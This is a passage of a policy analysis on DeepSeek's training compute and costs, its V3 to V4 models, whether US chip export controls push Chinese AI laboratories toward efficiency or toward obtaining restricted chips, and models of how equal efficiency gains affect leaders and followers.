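These ratios measure efficiency fairly only if the two models are equally good. V3 did better in DeepSeek's own tests, so the true gain over Llama may be larger. But Llama is an easy model to beat on efficiency, because Meta chose to build a dense model even though mixture of experts was several years old by then. A developer already using mixture of experts would have gained much less from copying V3.

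This count doesn't reflect eight-bit training and overlap, because they affect how long the operations take. Pre-training, the main stage in which the model reads its 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 340 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. Meta's published figure of 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B gives almost exactly the same speed. DeepSeek didn't get more out of each chip than Meta got from unrestricted ones, but its engineering seems to have made up for the H800's slow links and the extra traffic between experts, which would otherwise have made V3 much slower to train.

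Training Llama took more operations and more chip-hours than training V3, by about the same factor in each case. DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days on about an eighth as many chips as Meta used, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek arrived at its famous cost figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

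| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 accepts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (turning it into an assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are plausible for a model of this size. Anyone can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens the company reported.

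DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Such tests can take a lot of compute. The 8-bit trial, which tested just one technique, used two models. The larger one resembled V3's predecessor, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. By the same formula, one run of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of V3's own pre-training.

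The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and says he can't be certain the reports are true. At the same price per chip, the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million. 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. If the reports overstate the number of chips fivefold, the share is still only 3%.

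During post-training, DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning. The cost table does not list the cost of making that model.

The $5.576 million is still the rental value of one successful training run, but it was wrongly compared with American companies' total spending, which runs to billions. Amodei compares it with another single run, that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was four to nine times cheaper.

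In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. In a joint advisory (AA26-251A), the agencies argue that the $5.6 million omits the cost of data DeepSeek obtained this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

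DeepSeek may have paid very little for such data. At $10 per million tokens, about what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o output in late 2024, a billion tokens cost $10,000. If the agencies are right, the more important omission is the compute and research that American companies had put into the models DeepSeek copied. V3's training would still have taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but part of its quality would have come from those companies' compute. In that case, a developer with no stronger model to copy could not expect the same result from the same algorithms.

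Distillation seems to have mattered less for V3 than for later models. The agencies date the start of DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to late 2024, when V3's pre-training was already under way or nearly finished.

### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The company built it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

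Amodei guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed. He reasoned that the method was new, and that the first million dollars spent on a new method buys a large improvement. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000. Amodei also predicted that the stage would soon become expensive as companies scaled it up, and DeepSeek's next reports support that prediction. Post-training for V3 had taken 0.2% as many chip-hours as pre-training. For the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company budgeted more than 10% of the pre-training cost for post-training.

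The main technical change in V3.2 was sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. V3.2 first runs a quick scan, the "lightning indexer", to score all the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in sixty. The total work still grows with the square of the length because the scan covers every earlier token, but each comparison in the scan takes much less compute than one in full attention.

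DeepSeek tested the running costs on its own service, which used H800s, again at $2 per chip-hour, and found a large speed-up on long texts without a substantial loss in quality. It added sparse attention by training the existing V3.1 further, rather than training a new model from scratch. The further training used about 946 billion tokens, 6% of the number used to pre-train V3, so even this improvement took considerable compute.

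The company went further with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large model, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. Both accept texts of a million tokens. To make this practical, they compress the cache in two ways, in alternating layers. One kind of layer merges every four tokens into a single entry and then selects the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries, about 8,000 for a million tokens. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most.

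DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to write each token, and 10% as much cache. V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations and 7% as much cache. These savings shrink as texts get shorter. On a short question, V4-Pro probably needs more operations than V3.2, because attention accounts for little of the work and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

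DeepSeek also improved the overlap of communication and computation, and tested the new method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The method ran ordinary requests 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good implementation without overlap. Software that runs well on Ascend makes it easier to serve the models on Chinese hardware, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek trained them on that hardware.

The formula used for V3 gives a rough idea of how much compute the pre-training of the V4 models took:

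| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Flash took a quarter less compute than V3. Before post-training, it beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests but does worse on some programming and mathematics tests. V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best model, took about three times as much compute as V3, even though DeepSeek's algorithms had improved a great deal by then.

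### Did DeepSeek break the trend?

Many people saw DeepSeek's releases as a break with the past, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% after R1 came out. That same week, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. If a shortage of chips had made DeepSeek more efficient, its models should have been cheaper than ordinary progress alone would have made them.

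Amodei argues that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was in line with the existing trend. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. The American models that V3 came close to were roughly a year old, so an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He judges V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by an amount that halving the training budget would explain. A model that cost an eighth as much would therefore have been normal, and he concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best". The fourfold trend and the halving are his own guesses, and his essay is also a defence of export controls.

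RAND's rates for algorithms (a halving every eight months) and hardware (a doubling every two years) allow a check that doesn't depend on him. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3. Over that time, the two rates together would reduce the cost by a factor of

2^(21/8) × 2^(21/24) ≈ 11.

*LLMs4All* reports estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4's training cost, which is 9 to 18 times V3's $5.576 million. V3 is also better than the original GPT-4, so it was probably a little ahead of the trend.

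That isn't enough to establish a break from the trend, because the trend itself is uncertain. Combined with cheaper hardware, the 95% range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give for algorithmic progress allows for a 5-fold to 34-fold fall in cost over the 21 months, so a single model's cost would have to fall more than 34-fold to beat the trend clearly.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is more favourable to DeepSeek. V3 came out only five months later, so on trend it would be expected to need about 1.5 times less compute, but it needed 11.5 times less. Most of that gap comes from Meta's decision to train a dense model. V3 was therefore far more efficient than the best-known open model of 2024, but the comparison is much weaker evidence of how V3 compared with the most efficient methods in use at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about their methods.

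V4 is harder to compare with the trend. A year and a half of progress at 2.8 times a year should reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of almost 5, but V4-Flash used only a quarter less than V3 to do somewhat better than V3.2. That comparison probably understates DeepSeek's progress, because training a small model on a very large amount of text uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed to run it. The cost of running the models on long texts fell more steeply, but Amodei describes a similar change at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4 had 15 months earlier and did better on almost every test.

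V3 looks like a very good model that was slightly ahead of the existing trend. The new development, as Amodei points out, was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. A year after V3, however, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the gap between open models and the leading closed ones appeared to be widening. It attributed this partly to developers of open models putting too little compute into post-training.

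## Whether scarcity leads to efficiency in place of evasion

A chip shortage can push a company's researchers towards better algorithms while its buyers go on looking for chips wherever they can find them. DeepSeek's engineers were short of chips and built an efficient model, and the shortage may have made them efficient. Even if it did, that does not support the conclusion some people draw, that the company had no need of smuggled chips.

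### When a shortage directs research

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan later used it to explain why Japan, with little land per farmer, bred rice that responded well to fertiliser, while the United States, with plenty of land and few farm workers, built tractors.

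W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to lower their total costs. A dollar saved on chips is worth no more to a firm than a dollar saved on salaries, so expensive chips draw research towards saving chips only if that research now pays better than other research.

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two opposing effects of scarcity on the incentive to use an input more efficiently. A scarce input is expensive, so saving a unit of it is worth more. But firms also use less of it, so an invention that makes each unit more productive applies to fewer units. If other inputs can easily replace the scarce one, its price rises only a little, and research moves towards the abundant inputs instead. In a 2010 paper on labour shortages, Acemoglu found more generally that scarcity encourages technologies that reduce the value of an extra unit of the scarce input and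 discourages those that increase it.

Whether a chip shortage makes better algorithms more valuable depends on how the value to a developer changes with effective compute, E. The same relationship determines whether efficiency is a substitute for ungoverned compute. A shortage makes better algorithms more valuable if the developer has a fixed target and better algorithms are enough to reach it. It doesn't change their value if the developer's returns rise with log E, and it makes them less valuable if returns are proportional to E. This is one reason to expect the companies with the most chips to work hard on efficiency too.

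Whether scarcity shifts a developer's spending toward research depends on whether it raises the price of chips or limits their quantity. Suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between chips and research. If chips double in price, every possible division of the money buys half as many chips and yields half the effective compute, so the best division doesn't change. But if the developer would have spent $80 million on chips and can legally buy only $30 million worth, it has $50 million left over, which it can spend on research or on smuggled chips.

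DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have been in this position. He told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). So it is reasonable to think the controls moved some of DeepSeek's money into algorithms. However, research on algorithms needs chips for experiments, so a chip shortage also slows that research.

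### Did chip controls make Chinese laboratories efficient?

Brookings makes the claim most boldly: "Scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed just by adding more of the best hardware. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, likewise told AFP that the constraints had "forced" DeepSeek to train more efficient models (Prothom Alo's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*). John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET write more cautiously that limits on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations", and mention memory management and synthetic data.

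Chinese companies other than DeepSeek have also worked on efficiency. Chan (2026), who studies China at Brookings, testified to a US House committee that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, Moonshot AI had developed its own more efficient form of attention, and Alibaba was storing model parameters as 4-bit numbers. American companies also work on 4-bit numbers, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese laboratories, "largely out of necessity".

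Chan points out that these laboratories are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A company with less capital would have to economise even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

The best evidence that the controls directed research is DeepSeek's extensive work to compensate for the links that Nvidia had slowed in the H800. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this work with full-speed links. Mixture of experts saved far more arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence because it saves compute on any chip.

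Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have developed without export controls. The nearest comparison is with companies that never faced them, which also became more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, a period almost entirely before the first chip controls. OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, developed the first reasoning models. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that abundant hardware lets researchers work on different problems, and that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better with a tenth of their compute.

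The controls would backfire, as Brookings and others think they may, only if the extra efficiency outweighed the missing chips. A developer with half the chips it would have had without the controls must become twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been to break even. At the historical rate of improvement, that means being eight months ahead of the trend, or sixteen months with a quarter of the chips. DeepSeek-V3 looked only slightly ahead of the trend, and Liang called the embargo a major hurdle. Chan, who accepts that necessity drove the efficiency work, told the committee that the controls had slowed China's AI development in the near term.

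The controls could still backfire. Chan expects them to speed up Chinese chip development over the medium and long term. Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies had 41% of it. These companies still struggle to make enough advanced chips, because other controls keep the best manufacturing equipment out of China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a January 2026 paper, states that export controls have rarely stopped the spread of a technology in the long run. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful, developers will have ungoverned compute without smuggling, whether or not algorithms improve.

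### What earlier export controls did to innovation

For older export controls, economists can compare restricted firms with similar unrestricted ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories. It measures how much more the first group changed after the rule took effect, adjusting for differences between counties and in the firms' earlier growth and research.

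| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled products | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

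Chinese companies that had sold the controlled products to these firms increased their related patent applications even more, to over four times the earlier number. Among the importers, the increase in innovation came mostly from firms not owned by the state, which may make the result more relevant to a private company like DeepSeek.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because the Commerce Department considered the 18 products' military uses, how much of them the United States exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere, rather than choosing them at random. A more serious limitation for the argument about AI is that patent counts include inventions of every kind, so a Chinese-made replacement for an American component counts the same as a process that needs fewer components. Suppliers' response suggests that much of the new research went into replacements, which is closer to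 Huawei designing its own AI chips than to DeepSeek redesigning attention.

A different kind of restriction, the Commerce Department's Entity List, had the opposite effect. Exporters need a licence to send American goods and technology to the companies it names. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese firms in an international patent database. They matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for how often later patents cited them.

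The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Among firms without such ties, Cao and colleagues found no significant fall, and in some tests an increase. The firms with the most patents also had smaller declines. An AI laboratory with strong researchers of its own and no American collaborators would resemble the firms that fared best.

Smaller studies of the Entity List mostly find that research rises, at least eventually. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, which covers companies on China's stock markets from 2010 to 2017, finds that innovation suffered at first and that internal research spending rose only in the long run. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which uses data for 2017 to 2022, finds that both patents and research spending increased, mainly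 at firms facing strong competition and high production costs.

*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that the research intensity of restricted manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, and Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find that being put on the list significantly reduces revenue. If a firm's revenue fell by 14% and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by about 16% without any increase in research.

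The studies make it plausible that losing an input leads capable firms to do more research, but they provide little evidence on whether firms stop trying to get the input. In the study of the 2007 rule, firms did more research and imported less, but the fall in imports does not show that they stopped trying. The rule cut imports directly, and the import figures come from Chinese customs, which would not record smuggled goods.

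### How the same laboratories obtained chips

Chinese AI companies could legally use Chinese chips, buy the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for export, and rent restricted chips in other countries. Some used the export chips long after sales had stopped. Moonshot, for example, said that it used H800s for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* explains that the controls did not stop a company from renting abroad unless it was itself under sanctions. The rule of November 2026 changed that. Renting abroad before then was therefore not evasion in itself, but it shows that the companies still wanted more compute than they had at home.

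In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) give one of the first detailed accounts of a company combining efficiency with evasion. They say that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, used export-controlled chips and also found software and modelling techniques that got more out of weaker ones. They argue that it could run its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which were legal at the time, and present this as evidence that efficiency is eroding the controls. If they are right about the restricted chips, Tencent's case is also evidence that a company can become more efficient without giving up evasion.

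The US government has made a similar allegation about Moonshot, one of the companies Chan singled out for its efficient methods. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government said Moonshot had bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, so importing them without one would be evasion, but the rental may have been legal.

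Officials had published no technical evidence for such allegations, but in November 2026 an outside researcher, Will DePue, did. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looks for traces of hardware in the models. Before training begins, software fills a model with random starting values in a pattern that depends partly on the chip, and training does not completely erase that pattern. DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the chips and settings that would reproduce them. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models tested whose developers had named their hardware.

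Four Chinese laboratories appear to have switched to Blackwell from Hopper, the previous generation, which includes the H100 and the H800:

| Laboratory | Last major model started on Hopper | First major model started on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4 (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
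| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

DePue estimates that each of the Blackwell training runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. These estimates assume the laboratories trained the models on the same chips that produced the starting values, which is likely but not certain. The method can't show where the chips were or how the laboratories got access to them. A Blackwell chip rented in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one smuggled into Shanghai, so the results don't prove evasion, though they are strong evidence that these laboratories wanted better chips and obtained some.

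Separate evidence of smuggling comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), which reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a large data centre in Shanghai. The site is linked to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating for supplying compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

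Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, has admitted after years of denials that smugglers took its chips into China (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*). Fifteen security and AI specialists have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it had evidence that they were diverting chips. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on their letter, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

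DeepSeek is the most awkward case for the claim that efficiency replaces evasion. People cite the company to show that good algorithms make better chips unnecessary, but it apparently moved to better chips for its next big model, V4-Pro. The reason would be training time. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to pre-train as V3, so on V3's cluster of H800s, at the same speed, it would have taken more than five months, compared with less than two for V3.

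The newest models that Unemployment Labs could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Z.ai all appear to have been trained on Hopper chips rather than the newer Blackwell chips. Z.ai may have chosen efficiency in place of evasion, since it adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and stayed with older hardware. It may also have been unable to get Blackwell chips, or not yet have released a model trained on them. Evidence of training on Hopper chips doesn't show that a company obeyed the rules, because the method cannot distinguish an H800 from a restricted H100.

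### Why efficiency work need not displace evasion

Researchers and programmers improve algorithms, while managers, lawyers and buyers obtain chips, often through outside companies. A laboratory therefore does not gain a researcher when a buyer stops looking for chips.

Obtaining chips and improving algorithms compete for money. DePue estimates that the largest Blackwell clusters in his study cost $150 million to $200 million, which would pay for many researchers. But good AI researchers are also scarce, and a company may be unable to hire more at short notice. If Liang is right that DeepSeek had enough money but too few chips, spending on either chips or research did not force it to cut the other.

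Most ideas for better algorithms fail, while more chips almost certainly provide more compute, so a cautious company will want to invest in both. The more ideas its researchers have, the more chips they need to test them. An idea that works can also raise the price worth paying for an ungoverned chip, because the company can do more with each one.

Efficiency could still displace evasion in some circumstances, most clearly when a developer has a fixed task and stops looking for chips once it has enough. Efficiency could also change whether smuggling is worth the risk of punishment. Suppose smuggled chips would bring a company $10 million in benefits, and it expects penalties to cost it $8 million on average. If better algorithms reduce the benefit of extra chips to $6 million, the company will stop smuggling. If they raise it to $30 million, the same penalties will deter it even less. Even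 a company that still wants the chips may smuggle less if its efficiency has made it famous, because foreign customers and partners could leave if it were caught.

### What evidence would show displacement

Efficiency has replaced evasion only if a developer sought less ungoverned compute because its algorithms had improved. A good model trained on legal chips does not show this. DeepSeek, for example, had all the H800s it needed for V3's training run.

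Company disclosures are unlikely to settle whether scarcity leads to efficiency instead of evasion. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that developers seldom name their training hardware. Data on large clusters are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20% of China's AI computing performance, and warns that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips.

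The premium buyers pay for smuggled chips would be better evidence of whether efficiency displaces evasion than the number of chips smuggled, which also falls when enforcement improves. When DeepSeek publishes a method, every laboratory can use it at almost no cost. The premium should then fall if efficiency displaces evasion, because buyers need fewer smuggled chips, and rise if efficiency makes each chip more valuable. Researchers would have to allow for other changes at the same time, such as a customs crackdown, a new licence for legal sales or a larger supply from Huawei.

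The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad creates another opportunity to test this, because it takes a legal source of compute away from many Chinese laboratories at once. If they can replace it with better algorithms, demand for smuggled chips should stay about the same. If they can't, smugglers should be able to charge more.

As more laboratories publish models, hardware traces could provide a third test. Researchers could rank laboratories by how much their algorithms had improved and check whether the most improved ones waited longer before moving to restricted chips. With only about ten laboratories to compare, the result would be rough, and a well-run laboratory may be better at both research and buying chips. So far, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the laboratories best known for efficiency, have been among the first to move.

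## Relative position when everyone gains equally

When DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI and Google can use it too. A small developer may then be able to do more without getting any closer to the companies ahead of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) illustrates this with a tenfold gap in compute, which stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a new method. Gaps that large exist between real companies, as in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined.

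### Three actors and "Capability X"

Pilz, Heim and Brown give the standard model of equal gains in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An actor spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance those operations yield, measured technically, such as by the error in predicting text. Both functions rise over time, which produces the access effect (the same performance costs less) and the performance effect (the same budget yields more). The access effect can be very large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

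The model has three actors: a large investor working at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. An AI model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first, nobody can afford to reach that threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual.

To illustrate what happens to the lead in the meantime, suppose the three have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, X takes 1,000 units of effective compute, and efficiency triples every year.

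| Actor | Compute | Reaches X after | Large investor's effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | 100 | 2.1 years | 1,000 |
| Secondary actor | 10 | 4.2 years | 10,000 |
| Individual | 1 | 6.3 years | 100,000 |

Everyone eventually gets X, but their relative order stays the same. When the individual gets it, the large investor has 100 times the effective compute that X requires.

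Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions, and relax each of them later in the paper:

- Each actor's spending on compute stays constant.
- Every actor gets every improvement in efficiency.
- Actors can use only the models they train themselves.

The first assumption is clearly false for the leaders. AI companies' compute investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, which widens their lead. The other two assumptions fail when leaders keep their methods secret or followers use the leaders' models, because one side then gains more than the other.

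The two effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which asked whether algorithms that need less data would help data-poor companies catch up. The paper modelled the gain in several ways, and the choice affects whether the ratio between companies changes. If a better algorithm makes every example worth three, companies with 10 and 1 units of data end up with the equivalent of 30 and 3, and the ratio is still 10. If it instead adds two units to each company's data, as shared simulated data might, they end up with 12 and 3, and the ratio falls to 4. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually treat it as a multiplier, so an equal gain normally means the same factor for everyone.

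### Three measures of a lead

If a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1, tripling efficiency for both gives them 30 and 3 units of effective compute. Whether the follower has gained on the leader depends on how one measures the gap.

The ratio of effective compute is 10 before and after, because the same efficiency factor multiplies both sides and cancels.

The gap in test loss shrinks. Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and only the part above the floor (the reducible loss) falls with more compute. Suppose that reducible loss is proportional to E^−0.1, where E is effective compute, and that the follower starts with a reducible loss of 1. The gap is then

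- before the gain: 1 − 10^−0.1 = 1 − 0.794 = 0.206
- after the gain: 3^−0.1 − 30^−0.1 = 0.896 − 0.712 = 0.184

Each tripling reduces the absolute gap by about a tenth, but the leader's reducible loss remains 79% of the follower's.

The time lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Let both actors' effective compute grow by a factor of g each year, and let the leader have R times as much as the follower. The follower needs τ years to grow by a factor of R:

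g^τ = R, so τ = ln R ÷ ln g

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and physical compute stays fixed, a tenfold gap is a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If both sides also quadruple their physical compute every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the lag falls to about 11 months.

| Measure | After one tripling for both | If shared progress speeds up from 3 to 12 times a year |
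|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute | Stays at 10 | Stays at 10 |
| Gap in reducible loss | Falls from 0.206 to 0.184 | Falls faster |
| Time lag | Stays at 2.1 years | Falls to 11 months |

The time lag between leader and follower is a poor guide to whether the follower is catching up. It can halve because the whole field has sped up, while the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute.

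These lags agree with a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The lags depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of that rate from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of less than seven months, even if nobody bought more chips.

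If a follower triples its compute by smuggling or unlocking chips, the ratio falls from 10 to 3.3 and, by the same formula, the lag falls by ln 3 ÷ ln g years. That is a full year when effective compute triples annually, but only about five months when it grows 12-fold. Evasion saves less time when shared progress is faster, but everyone also advances further in each month. These effects cancel out, so the reduction in the ratio is the same however good the shared algorithms are.

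If the leader stops, the follower may need longer than its current lag to catch up, because some of its progress may come from the leader. In an illustrative scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the frontier. If the leader halts, this contribution disappears as the gap closes, and catching up takes 12 months. If both countries instead pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the capability gap stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to close it by secretly resuming work falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

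### Performance ceilings and diminishing returns

Equal efficiency gains narrow the lead when the leader's performance has little room to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Better algorithms still make such a system cheaper for a newcomer (the access effect), but they can barely improve the leader's (the performance effect).

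Some ceilings are technical, such as when a model has learned everything it can about a task from its training data. Others are practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises 20 commands does not become more useful when its underlying model learns rare words.

Chess shows that convergence can be complete for one goal but not for another. In 1997 it took a purpose-built IBM supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Any cheap smartphone can do it now, so a larger computer no longer helps someone who only wants to beat humans, though it still helps against other chess programs.

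A leader can keep its customers even after a follower matches its model's performance. It may have built the model into products that people already use, or its costs may be lower than a smaller company can achieve.

With diminishing returns, performance approaches a limit without reaching it, and the effect can take a long time to matter. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss gap takes a shared efficiency gain of about 1,000 times, or more than six years if efficiency triples every year. With an exponent of 0.155, as in a widely used scaling law for language models, it takes a gain of about 90 times, or about four years.

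### The meek-models argument

Diminishing returns might erode a leader's advantage even if its spending grows without limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

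They calculate each developer's loss from the scaling law

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor. Both developers' losses fall towards the floor, so the difference between them must eventually disappear. It grows at first, because the leader's loss falls faster, and peaks at

t = (1 ÷ (α ln g_i)) × ln(ln(g_s g_i) ÷ ln g_s)

Here α is the exponent, 0.155, g_i is the growth in the leader's spending, and g_s is the shared growth from hardware and algorithms. With the values above, the peak comes after 3.3 years. The same values also give the other two measures of the lead:

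| Years after the start | Ratio of compute | Time lag | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 | 1.6 years | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 4.8 years | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 9.6 years | 0.01 |

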